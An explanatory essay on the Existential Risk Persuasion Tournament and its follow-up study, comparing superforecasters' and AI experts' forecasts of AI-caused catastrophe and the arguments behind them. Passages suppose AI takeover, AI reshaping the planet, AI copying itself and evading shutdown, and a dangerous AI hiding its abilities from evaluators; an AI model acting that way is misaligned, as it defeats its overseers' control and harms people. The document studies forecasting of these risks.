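# Superforecasters' doubts about AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

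## What the tournament asked and how far apart the groups were

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran it from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated how likely artificial intelligence, nuclear war, disease and other dangers were to kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also spent months trying to change one another's minds. Roughly half were experts on these dangers. The others were superforecasters, generalists who had made accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments run by the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded.

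The two groups disagreed on most questions, and most of all about AI. The superforecasters expected AI to advance more slowly than the AI experts did, and they thought it far less likely to kill vast numbers of people. A person can accept either of these claims and reject the other.

### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the XPT, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the plan dated from the summer of 2021. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had recently published *The Precipice*, which had a table of his personal estimates of each risk, and people kept citing the table because there was little else to cite. Karger and Tetlock wanted to ask many experts and proven forecasters the same questions at once.

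The organisers spent about six months on definitions. The XPT defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the end of humanity or a fall in population below 5,000. Because both definitions count deaths, a future in which AI systems took control of the world but left most people alive would meet neither. A forecaster could therefore give low probabilities on these questions and still worry a good deal about that outcome.

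The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, writing with the institute. Rose Hadshar, who had earlier written up the AI-risk results with the institute, gives the two numbers the other way round. Williams must be right, since Hadshar's own table has 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI risk. The experts came from several fields, and on any one topic the figures that matter are those of the domain experts, the people forecasting in their own field, who number about 30 for AI risk.

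The tournament had 59 questions, according to Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Everyone answered the main ones about catastrophe and extinction. Each participant also got a random selection of shorter-range questions, such as how much money would go into the largest AI training run.

The tournament had four stages. First, each participant forecast without seeing anyone else's numbers. Then the organisers formed separate teams of superforecasters and experts and asked for revised forecasts. In the third stage they merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to revise its own. Participants had to write down their reasons at every stage, and each team compiled a wiki with the best case for its median forecast and the plausible cases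 for going higher or lower. The participants wrote more than five million words.

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave a probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the organisers rewarded those who predicted the others best. They hoped that if everyone else was trying to get the answer right, the best way to predict their answer would be to work out the right one.

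There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring works. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to different incentives. Those under reciprocal scoring did as well as those paid according to real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group. But such an experiment needs questions whose answers can be checked, so it can't show that the method works for events 80 years away.

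Bonuses also went to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other people's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

### The forecasts of AI risk

Hadshar reports the median, or middle, forecast in each group.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
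| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction about eight times as likely. They put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in 5,000, which is 200 times the superforecasters' one in a million. That last ratio is unreliable. Karger points out that researchers know very little about how well people forecast rare events, because waiting will almost never reveal whether one in a thousand or one in a million was the better number. The wording of a question can also change the estimates a great deal. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement noted that, in the survey of the public that ran alongside the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were six orders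 of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied, in a personal capacity, that the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's own participants, though nobody had tested this.

The XPT also asked about catastrophe and extinction from any cause by 2100. The superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 9% and of extinction at 1%, while the experts put them at 20% and 6%. These figures are easy to confuse with the ones for AI, as Karger did at one point in the interview when speaking from memory.

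In percentage points, the two groups differed more on AI than on any other risk, and according to the institute's announcement they were closest on nuclear war. As a ratio, though, the gap on nuclear war was almost as large as the one on AI. Nuclear experts gave a 0.5% chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 and superforecasters about 0.07%, a sevenfold difference. Karger describes a general pattern in which specialists worried more about their own field than superforecasters did, so part of the disagreement about AI may not be specific to AI.

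The organisers kept questions about pathogens out of the main tournament because the institute's funders were concerned about spreading dangerous information. They asked them afterwards in a one-off survey, with no debate, so the answers are less directly comparable with those on other risks. The superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.8% from engineered pathogens and 1% from natural ones. They put the chance of extinction at 0.01% and 0.0018% respectively, far below their figure for AI.

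The groups agreed almost exactly on one topic, the risk of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. Both put it at about 0.004%. Karger thinks they agreed because this is the topic where a base rate is easiest to find. A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class, and forecasters use it as a starting point. Asteroid impacts have a record going back millions of years, but advanced AI has none, so a forecaster has to choose a reference class for it. Many superforecasters chose the long run of earlier failed predictions about AI.

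The superforecasters took AI seriously as a risk, even though their probabilities were low. They thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, at 4%, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. When surveyed on how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second only when asked, in the survey after the tournament, how to spend $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing.

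### The forecasts of AI progress

The groups were closer together on how fast AI would improve. One question asked when a system that counted as "advanced AI" would first exist. It had to be a single system that met four criteria:

- It could reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which a questioner tries hard to tell the machine from a person.
- It could answer questions competently across diverse fields of expertise.
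- It could do well on the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks.
- It could learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Both groups were very unsure, with 90% ranges of 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters and 2029 to 2100 for the experts.

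Another question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. AGI is roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance for 2030, and the AI experts gave it 9%. For 2100, the figures were 75% and 87%. On this wording, at least, most superforecasters expected AGI within the century.

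These numbers come from very few experts. Nine AI experts answered the question about advanced AI, and five answered the one about Bostrom. Including experts from every field raises the count to only 12 to 15 people and lowers the forecast for 2030 from 9% to 3%. The problem is worse for economic growth. The XPT asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2100. Five AI experts gave a median of 25%, against 2.75% for the superforecasters, and Karger called this one of the strongest disagreements outside the risk questions. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in the survey after the tournament, their median was 5%, against 3% for the superforecasters.

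That survey offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion, and the answers are inconsistent. The same AI experts gave a 15% chance of growth above 15% by 2070, which is incompatible with a chance of only 5% by 2100. The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance when the survey defined it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a comparable upheaval. In the tournament, they had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. The forecasts of progress are best read as a rough sign of direction, while the risk forecasts come from larger groups.

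The survey is still the best evidence on whether the superforecasters gave low estimates of risk because they expected slow progress. It asked people to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070 and then estimate the chance of human extinction. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' figure for 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, so the superforecasters' doubts about speed can't account for most of the gap. They also doubted that advanced AI would wipe people out, at least in this century. With the deadline moved to 2200, the figures were 3% and 7%, which are proportionally much closer, so part of the remaining disagreement may have been about how soon the harm would come.

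### What the debate changed

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had substantially changed the other's views. According to the institute's announcement, this was true even of the most active participants, who could earn money by persuading others. A follow-up study in 2023 examined why.

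Superforecasters' forecasts moved closer together over the tournament, with the spread shrinking by 38% on the date of advanced AI and by 42% on the Bostrom question. Among the AI experts, the spread grew by 35% on the first question and 207% on the second, though with five people in the sample, one or two changes of mind could produce the larger figure.

Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. All the tournament forecasts were therefore made before most people had used a capable language model. The survey that followed the tournament began before the release and ran until February 2023.

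### Who the experts were, and what the scores rewarded

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the gravest dangers. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage of the full report that a reader quotes beneath the institute's announcement. Recruitment helps to explain the difference, because the call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the movement's forum in 2022. Another reader cites dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so dropout further narrowed a group of experts that recruitment had already shaped.

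Self-selection is a real weakness of the 3% figure for extinction. The figure comes from some 30 AI specialists who chose to spend months on existential risks, and it may be well above what AI researchers at large would say. But selection could also have narrowed the gap between the groups. Karger remembers three superforecasters who declined to join because they thought the risks were not real, and suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the problem. Karger also takes some comfort in the similarity between the experts' numbers and those in earlier surveys, though this is reassuring only if those surveys did not draw on the same circles.

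The experts also don't seem to have borrowed the movement's best-known numbers. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, and they cover any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, which is broader than extinction. The AI experts' estimates for AI were well below Ord's, while the nuclear experts' estimates for nuclear war were well above his.

The other doubt is whether reciprocal scores support the superforecasters' low estimates. In both groups, people with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The best-scoring fifth of the superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best-scoring fifth of the AI experts put it at 0.24%, which is below the median for superforecasters as a whole. If people who are better at predicting other people's forecasts are also better at predicting events, this supports the low estimates.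 Hadshar notes some evidence that the two skills go together over short ranges, but there is no such evidence over decades.

The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say, so their high scores may show only that they knew their own group well. A similar effect could explain the pattern among the experts, since an expert who already thought like a superforecaster would have found it easier to guess what superforecasters thought. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people with strong fears about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. That mistake lowers their reciprocal scores whether or not their fears are justified.

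Real outcomes will be a better test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the questions that resolve by 2030 should show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years also hold different views about long-term risk.

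## The argument from past overoptimism, premise by premise

The XPT teams' written rationales, which Hadshar collected and sorted, contain three different arguments from history. All three start from a base rate and end with a low estimate, so they are easy to confuse, but a forecaster could reject one and keep the others.

One argument is that people who predict AI progress have usually been too optimistic. A team wrote that the idea of AI was about 75 years old, "with many optimistic predictions in that time period". Two teams brought up the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, and one cited his predictions for 2019. Some participants made the same complaint about newer forecasts. One team thought Metaculus, a public forecasting site, underestimated how hard it would be to build a single AI that could do several different things.

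Another argument is that technological progress often slows before the job is done. The clearest example in the rationales is the driverless car. One team wrote that the first 90% of that problem takes about 10% of the work. The same team said that earlier machine-learning methods had greatly expanded what computers could do before reaching their limits. Peter McCluskey, who took part in the XPT, writes in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that skeptics also remembered the internet as having done less for economic growth than people had predicted.

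The remaining argument is that humanity has survived everything so far and would be hard to kill off. One team pointed to people's "proven ability to adapt to massive changes in conditions" and to how widely they are spread over the earth. This argument doesn't depend on any view about AI progress. But humanity's survival so far is weak statistical evidence, because only a species that had survived could examine its own record, and nothing in that record involves a machine more intelligent than people.

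According to McCluskey, many superforecasters thought the latest advances in AI were probably just another round of the hype that had ended in disappointment before. To get from there to a low risk of extinction takes five steps:

1. Past forecasts of AI ran ahead of events.
2. That record is a guide to how far to trust present forecasts.
3. The AI of 2022 belongs in the same reference class as the earlier disappointments.
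4. So progress will be slow.
5. So the risk by 2100 is low.

### Whether the old record still applied in 2022

Step 1 is broadly right about the older predictions. But the rationales support it with examples rather than a count of hits and misses, and people are more likely to remember a bold prediction that failed than a dull one that came true. The team that cited the predictions for 2019 added that the pattern did not always hold.

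More recent forecasts looked too pessimistic about AI progress. One team wrote that machine-learning research had lately been "reaching milestones faster than expected". Another cited a Hypermind forecasting contest in which participants had underestimated progress on most of the AI benchmarks.

A team also compared two surveys of AI researchers. In 2016, the researchers' combined forecast gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2061, 45 years away. In 2022, the date was 2059, 37 years away. If researchers always expected human-level AI to be the same number of years off, as the skeptics' account suggests, the date should have moved six years later. Instead, it moved two years earlier. The change is small and concerns what researchers expected, not what they achieved, but it doesn't fit the skeptics' account.

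The skeptics replied that most of the milestones reached early were in narrow domains, and one team wrote that "domain-specific AI is not the same as AGI". A program can beat every forecast at recognising images without solving the harder problem of general intelligence.

McCluskey objected to step 2. He signed up as a superforecaster but thought most of the others were underrating AI. He could easily see how someone who followed AI through news headlines would see 75 years of hype, with human-level AI always about 30 years away. He accepted that record but denied that it still applied. He thought the field had overstated its progress for decades and then quickly switched to understating it, which he conceded was unusual for an industry.

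McCluskey had trouble proving this to anyone. It seemed to him that the most general AI system of around 2012 could replace under 1% of human cognition, and that by 2022 the figure was about 10%, but he couldn't back this up with solid evidence. His main success was with a participant who found it mysterious how an AI could ever understand causality. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of cause and effect, and the problem began to look solvable. But he suspected that the participant had other similar doubts that never came up.

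It is understandable that the superforecasters were unmoved by the claim that this time is different. The people behind the failed predictions would have said the same thing, and an insider's impression is poor evidence against a long record. But a forecaster who sticks to the base rate will be right every year until the pattern breaks, and the base rate can't be used to predict which year that will be. Karger and colleagues accept that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to anticipate unprecedented events.

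Step 3 depends on whether the AI of 2022 was different in kind from earlier AI. Those who thought so relied on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that building AGI requires only larger models with more data and computing power, not further theoretical breakthroughs. One team pointed to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI that could do simple arithmetic although nobody had programmed it to. Another cited Gato, a system from DeepMind, as proof that one AI could handle diverse tasks. If the hypothesis was right, the earlier disappointments were a poor guide to future progress, because they came from methods that did not keep improving with size.

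Most teams recorded doubts about this. Some participants expected that AGI would need at least one new breakthrough, and nobody can say when a breakthrough will come. Others thought that training data would run short, since people have never digitized most of what they do. One team warned more generally against extrapolating from a chart, because a technology that follows an S-shaped curve looks exponential in its early years, when nobody can tell where the curve will bend.

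That last point is true, but it supports the skeptics less than it seems to, because if nobody can tell where the curve will bend, they can't say that it is about to. One team ran into this problem when forecasting how efficiently computers could learn to classify images. Efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years, and the team concluded that "base rate thinking does not help much with this question" and that stagnation was perhaps as plausible as further exponential growth. Another team, looking at the same number, observed that such rates usually "revert to the mean", though it granted that the technology was young.

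More broadly, the skeptics replied that people with short timelines gave too much weight to the last year or two of impressive models and ignored the other seven decades. This is a reasonable warning against excitement, but it is circular as an argument for step 3, because how much weight the recent years deserve depends on the question in dispute, which was whether something had changed. Evidence from after 2022 can settle more of that question than argument could, and the Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the forecasts on AI benchmarks.

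### How slow "slow" was

Even if the first three steps hold, they justify discounting optimistic forecasts but don't establish how large the discount should be. The superforecasters' discount was modest. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, 38 years away, while the AI experts' was 24 years away. The superforecasters therefore expected a wait a little over 50% longer, with advanced AI still arriving well before 2100.

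A model of AI progress gives another view of what they expected. Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, built a model that estimates how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, and when developers could afford it. With Epoch's own inputs, which extend historical trends, the median date was 2036. When Hadshar replaced some of those inputs with forecasts from the XPT, the date moved to 2052 for the experts and 2065 for the superforecasters. (The experts here come from several fields, because too few AI experts had answered.)

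The largest cause of the difference was disagreement about how fast spending on training would grow. Epoch's range was 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters' was about 6% to 11% and the experts' about 6% to 20%, so the experts also expected spending growth to slow markedly. Their reasons were mostly about technologies stalling. One team thought that the cost of the largest training runs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Another relayed a suggestion that the recent spending was "just researchers showing off" and that companies would soon come to their senses. Several cited a DeepMind result as a sign that models were already outgrowing the supply of text.

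Yet the superforecasters doubted AI's economic effects far more than these inputs can explain. With their numbers, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. In the survey after the tournament, they put the chance at about 4%, where transformative AI meant world output growing by more than 15% in a year. Either they thought computing power would not be enough, or they thought very capable AI could arrive without making the economy grow that fast. The comparison with the internet suggests that at least some held the second view.

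### From slow progress to low risk

Step 5 is the weakest. Slow progress makes the risk by 2100 low only if AI arrives too late to do its damage this century, or if it would do little damage whenever it arrived. We can separate these two doubts, at least roughly, using the same survey.

Participants estimated the chance of AGI by 2070 and, assuming it arrived by then, the chance of human extinction by 2100. Multiplying the two estimates gives the chance that both happen. Swapping one estimate at a time between the groups shows how much each doubt matters.

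| AGI by 2070 | Extinction by 2100, given that AGI | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: 13% | Superforecasters: 1% | 0.13% |
| AI experts: 20% | Superforecasters: 1% | 0.20% |
| Superforecasters: 13% | AI experts: 6% | 0.78% |
| AI experts: 20% | AI experts: 6% | 1.2% |

The superforecasters' figure would have risen by about half if they had adopted the experts' view of when AGI would come, and sixfold if they had adopted the experts' view of how deadly it would be. So doubt about AGI's arrival explains much less of the gap than doubt about its deadliness.

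This calculation is only an illustration. The person with the median view on arrival may not have the median view on deadliness, so the product of the two medians may not be anyone's actual opinion. The medians also hide a wide spread, since about 26% of the superforecasters put AGI by 2070 at 50% or more. The products leave out AGI arriving after 2070, when most superforecasters expected it. As Hadshar points out, the survey question did not specify AI as the cause of the extinction, so the conditional figures may include other dangers, such as nuclear war.

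The result also depends on the choice of milestone, so it is less secure than it looks in the table. The survey asked the same questions about transformative AI, defined by 15% growth. Superforecasters gave it a 3.8% chance of arriving by 2070 and AI experts gave it 15%, a fourfold difference. If it did arrive, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and experts put it at 3%, a threefold difference. On these figures, doubt about arrival matters only slightly more than doubt about extinction after arrival. The AGI version is probably the better guide, because the experts' 15% contradicts their own answer about growth by 2100.

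Other evidence supports the same conclusion as the AGI version. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the 2023 follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, asked a group of skeptics, most of them superforecasters, and a group of worried experts about AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100 and the worried experts gave 88%, but the two groups still disagreed widely about the danger.

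Speed was still in dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues list how long AI would take to far exceed human ability in all relevant domains as one of the main sources of disagreement. An AI that can do most office work could not necessarily defeat humanity. Some skeptics also said that an AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from differing views on how powerful it would become.

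### The rival reference class

The worried experts in the follow-up study also cited a base rate, arguing that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. On this view, humanity's prospects are bad as soon as AI is much more capable than people. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely.

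These two reference classes don't really conflict with the record of failed AI predictions, which is evidence about when advanced AI will arrive. The fate of large mammals is evidence about what happens afterwards. A person could believe both that forecasters consistently predict advanced AI too early and that humanity will be in grave danger once it arrives. This is another reason why step 5 does not follow from step 4.

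The comparison with other species also has problems. The experts' example is of a single species, humans, so the many extinctions it caused are not independent cases. Many animals survived the arrival of humans, and no other animal designed and trained the species that displaced it. But the assumption of slow change has a similar defect, since it comes from a past in which people were always the most capable agents. Neither class contains a case much like AGI, and a forecaster's choice between them largely determines the forecast. The participants also disagreed about theoretical arguments with several logical steps. The worried group gave them weight, while the skeptics tended to doubt that they were much use in forecasting.

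### Why the superforecasters thought people would survive AGI

The team rationales date from before the survey, but they probably explain the 1%. One team reported that the most common argument against extinction was that killing all but 5,000 people is incredibly difficult. Hadshar quotes another team's observation that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, who do not rely on the rest of civilisation at all. An AI would have to hunt such people down, and it would have little reason to, because they could not threaten it. One team compared them to raccoons, which nobody expects an AGI to exterminate.

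This is a good argument against the scenario in which an AI kills people because they are in its way, but it is weaker against one in which an AI changes the planet. Participants with higher forecasts imagined an AI that lowered the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cooled the earth because computers run better in the cold. Such changes would reach people in the Sahara without the AI having to search for them. The large mammals also didn't have to be rivals of humans to die out.

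Remoteness also does little to explain the forecasts of catastrophe. An AI could kill 10% of humanity without reaching any remote villages, yet the superforecasters thought this about a sixth as likely as the experts did. They must have had other reasons for thinking AI less dangerous.

One argument was that people would fight back. A team argued that an AI bent on killing everyone would first need to control mines, chip supplies and robot factories, while the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other powers tried to stop it. AI could also help the defenders, for instance by making it easier to develop vaccines against engineered diseases. These defences take time, as another team acknowledged about vaccines, so they work best if the danger builds slowly and visibly. Participants who expected an AI to improve itself rapidly, or to outwit and manipulate people, did not think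 humanity would get that much warning.

The superforecasters' other main reason for doubt was regulation. The more optimistic participants thought that governments would regulate AI if it became dangerous, and that nobody would give it control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. One forecaster saw no reason to give AI control of nuclear weapons, because nuclear warfare has built-in delays that make a faster decision worthless. Others answered that armed forces were already looking for faster ways to respond to a suspected nuclear attack, and that people would gradually hand over control of vital systems for efficiency and convenience.

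## Whether longer debate changed their minds

After the XPT, several readers and participants complained that its debate about AI had been too limited to change anyone's mind. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, mixed in with a dozen other questions, was too little for even a smart person to absorb them. McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird, another participant, remembered that comments and chat messages declined as the tournament went on. Rosenberg and colleagues quote all three in their account of the follow-up study, which they designed partly to find out whether the critics were right.

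The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The skeptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the XPT. The concerned group consisted of 11 people worried about AI, a mix of safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group.

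The skeptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, on why this century might be the most important in history. Most of them also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists, including some from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

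### How far the forecasts moved

Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover) by 2100. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Outside events explain a good deal of even this small convergence. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were beginning to respond. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said that society was taking the danger more seriously, or was more likely to regulate AI, than they had assumed, and one of these three lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%. Only one of the six said outright that the discussions had contributed to the change, by drawing attention to futures in which an AI takes over without killing everyone at once.

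Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and the group's average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so the small rise in the median doesn't mean that skeptics generally became more concerned. One went from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about the period when AIs would have growing control over people but not yet be clearly superior to them. Another, who started at 0.000001%, reasoned that events in the next seven years had about an even chance of changing the forecast, almost certainly upwards. This skeptic took that as a sign that the forecast was already too low and multiplied it by ten, then later raised it to 0.0001%, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

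The skeptics' steadiness may show less than it seems to, because the researchers chose them for their low forecasts. To qualify, a person had to have forecast less than a 1% chance of extinction from AI in the XPT. That cutoff was not strict, since the median superforecaster had forecast 0.38%. But the chosen group started lower, at 0.10%, even though its question covered more than extinction. They had also kept their low forecasts through months of argument in the XPT, so the selection may have missed the superforecasters who were easiest to persuade.

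The study shows that people like these can spend the equivalent of two working weeks on the case for AI risk and still reject it, but not how a typical superforecaster would react. The skeptics' steadiness is not a reason to think they were right, since five of the 11 concerned participants did not change their forecasts at all. Because no comparison group followed the news without debating, the study cannot cleanly separate the effect of the debate from that of GPT-4.

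### Whether they understood each other

At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' answers matched well. The concerned participants knew that the skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. The skeptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment, getting an AI to want what people want it to want, was hard and unsolved. But the skeptics were much more likely to cite caution about unlikely but terrible outcomes as a good reason for concern, presumably because the concerned group didn't think the outcome was unlikely.

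Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as evidence against the complaint about poor engagement, calling it "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can state an argument correctly without appreciating its strength, and some participants still said that the other side misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group, while one skeptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group. But Alexander's explanation doesn't work for these skeptics, because they had heard the case at length from people its supporters had picked, and they could repeat it.

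### What could change their minds by 2030

Perhaps the two sides expected different things to happen over the next few years. If so, the disagreement should shrink as events show who was right. To test this, the participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers might change someone's forecast of catastrophe. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

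The question that did most to narrow the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR or similar evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether leading AI models could be dangerous. The median skeptic gave such a conclusion a 1% chance. If it happened, the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

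A tenfold rise sounds like open-mindedness, but the forecast also has to allow for the other 99%. The two possible future forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average out to the present one:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%

This makes *x* about 0.09%. So a skeptic with these numbers is 99% sure of moving down by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. (These are group medians, so they may not describe any one person, and the median that Rosenberg and colleagues report for this second case is 0.10%.)

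The same limit applies to anyone with a very low forecast. A person at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of someday being at 1%. The small expected movement is therefore partly due to arithmetic and is not in itself a sign of stubbornness. To allow for this, the researchers compared each question with an oracle that would reveal whether AI causes a catastrophe. The most useful question for the median skeptic was worth 9.5% as much as the oracle, compared with 5.3% for the median concerned participant. On this measure, the skeptics were at least as open to evidence as the concerned participants.

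Here are some of the questions, with each group's median answers. Before considering them, the skeptics estimated 0.1% and the concerned group 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: skeptics | Chance: concerned | Risk if it happens: skeptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
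| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI can reliably write 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 70% | 65% | 0.12% | 25% |

The evaluators' question was the best shared crux, but answering it would close only about 5% of the gap in a typical pairing of a skeptic with a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a skeptic they call Blake, who began at 0.20%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who began at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, leaving them further apart. If evaluators didn't find them, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. The expected convergence, about one percentage point, comes from Yael becoming less worried if the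 abilities aren't found.

Some participants would have moved much more, and the same finding could move them in opposite directions. A skeptic called Kim would have gone from 0.02% to 5%, fearing a self-copying AI that nobody could detect or hunt down. A concerned participant called Ume would have dropped from 60% to 3%. Ume argued that a dangerous AI clever enough to pass such a test would probably also be clever enough to hide its abilities, so an AI that revealed them would probably be safe.

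Progress in AI's abilities had surprisingly little effect on the skeptics' forecasts of catastrophe. They thought it more likely than not that AI would write long, reliable programs by 2030, but this did not change their median forecast. They also gave AI a better chance than the concerned group did of solving a famous mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2030. If it did, the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe would still be only 0.12%. So even if AI progressed much faster than these skeptics expected, they might not think they had been wrong about the danger.

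The most informative question for the skeptics was whether other superforecasters would change their minds, while for the concerned group it was whether respected alignment researchers would. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said a change of mind by those researchers would make no difference to them. One, called Gus, explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were merely conforming, and think they took a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable for each person, but it works poorly as an early warning if all the superforecasters are watching one another.

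These results are less conclusive than they seem. The researchers tested the questions one at a time, so they don't know how people would react if several surprising things happened together. Participants also spent only about ten minutes on most questions, and some answers changed a lot when they took longer. After ten minutes, the median skeptic gave a 15% chance that the United States would adopt four of 12 listed AI policies by 2030, but after about an hour, the median skeptic gave a 50% chance that it would adopt five. People may also be bad at predicting what would change their forecasts. The concerned group mostly expected new policies to have little effect on their forecasts, yet several members lowered theirs during the project because of the political response to AI.

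### Agreement about the long run

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at most economically relevant work by 2100. They also gave similar estimates of the chance that AI would cause severe harm over the next thousand years, with the skeptics at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Severe harm meant extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale, on which the median country scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

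The two groups differed in when they expected the harm. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of it before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% after that. The skeptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20% for the same periods. So the skeptics were not confident that AI would turn out well. Several thought their own forecasts were alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

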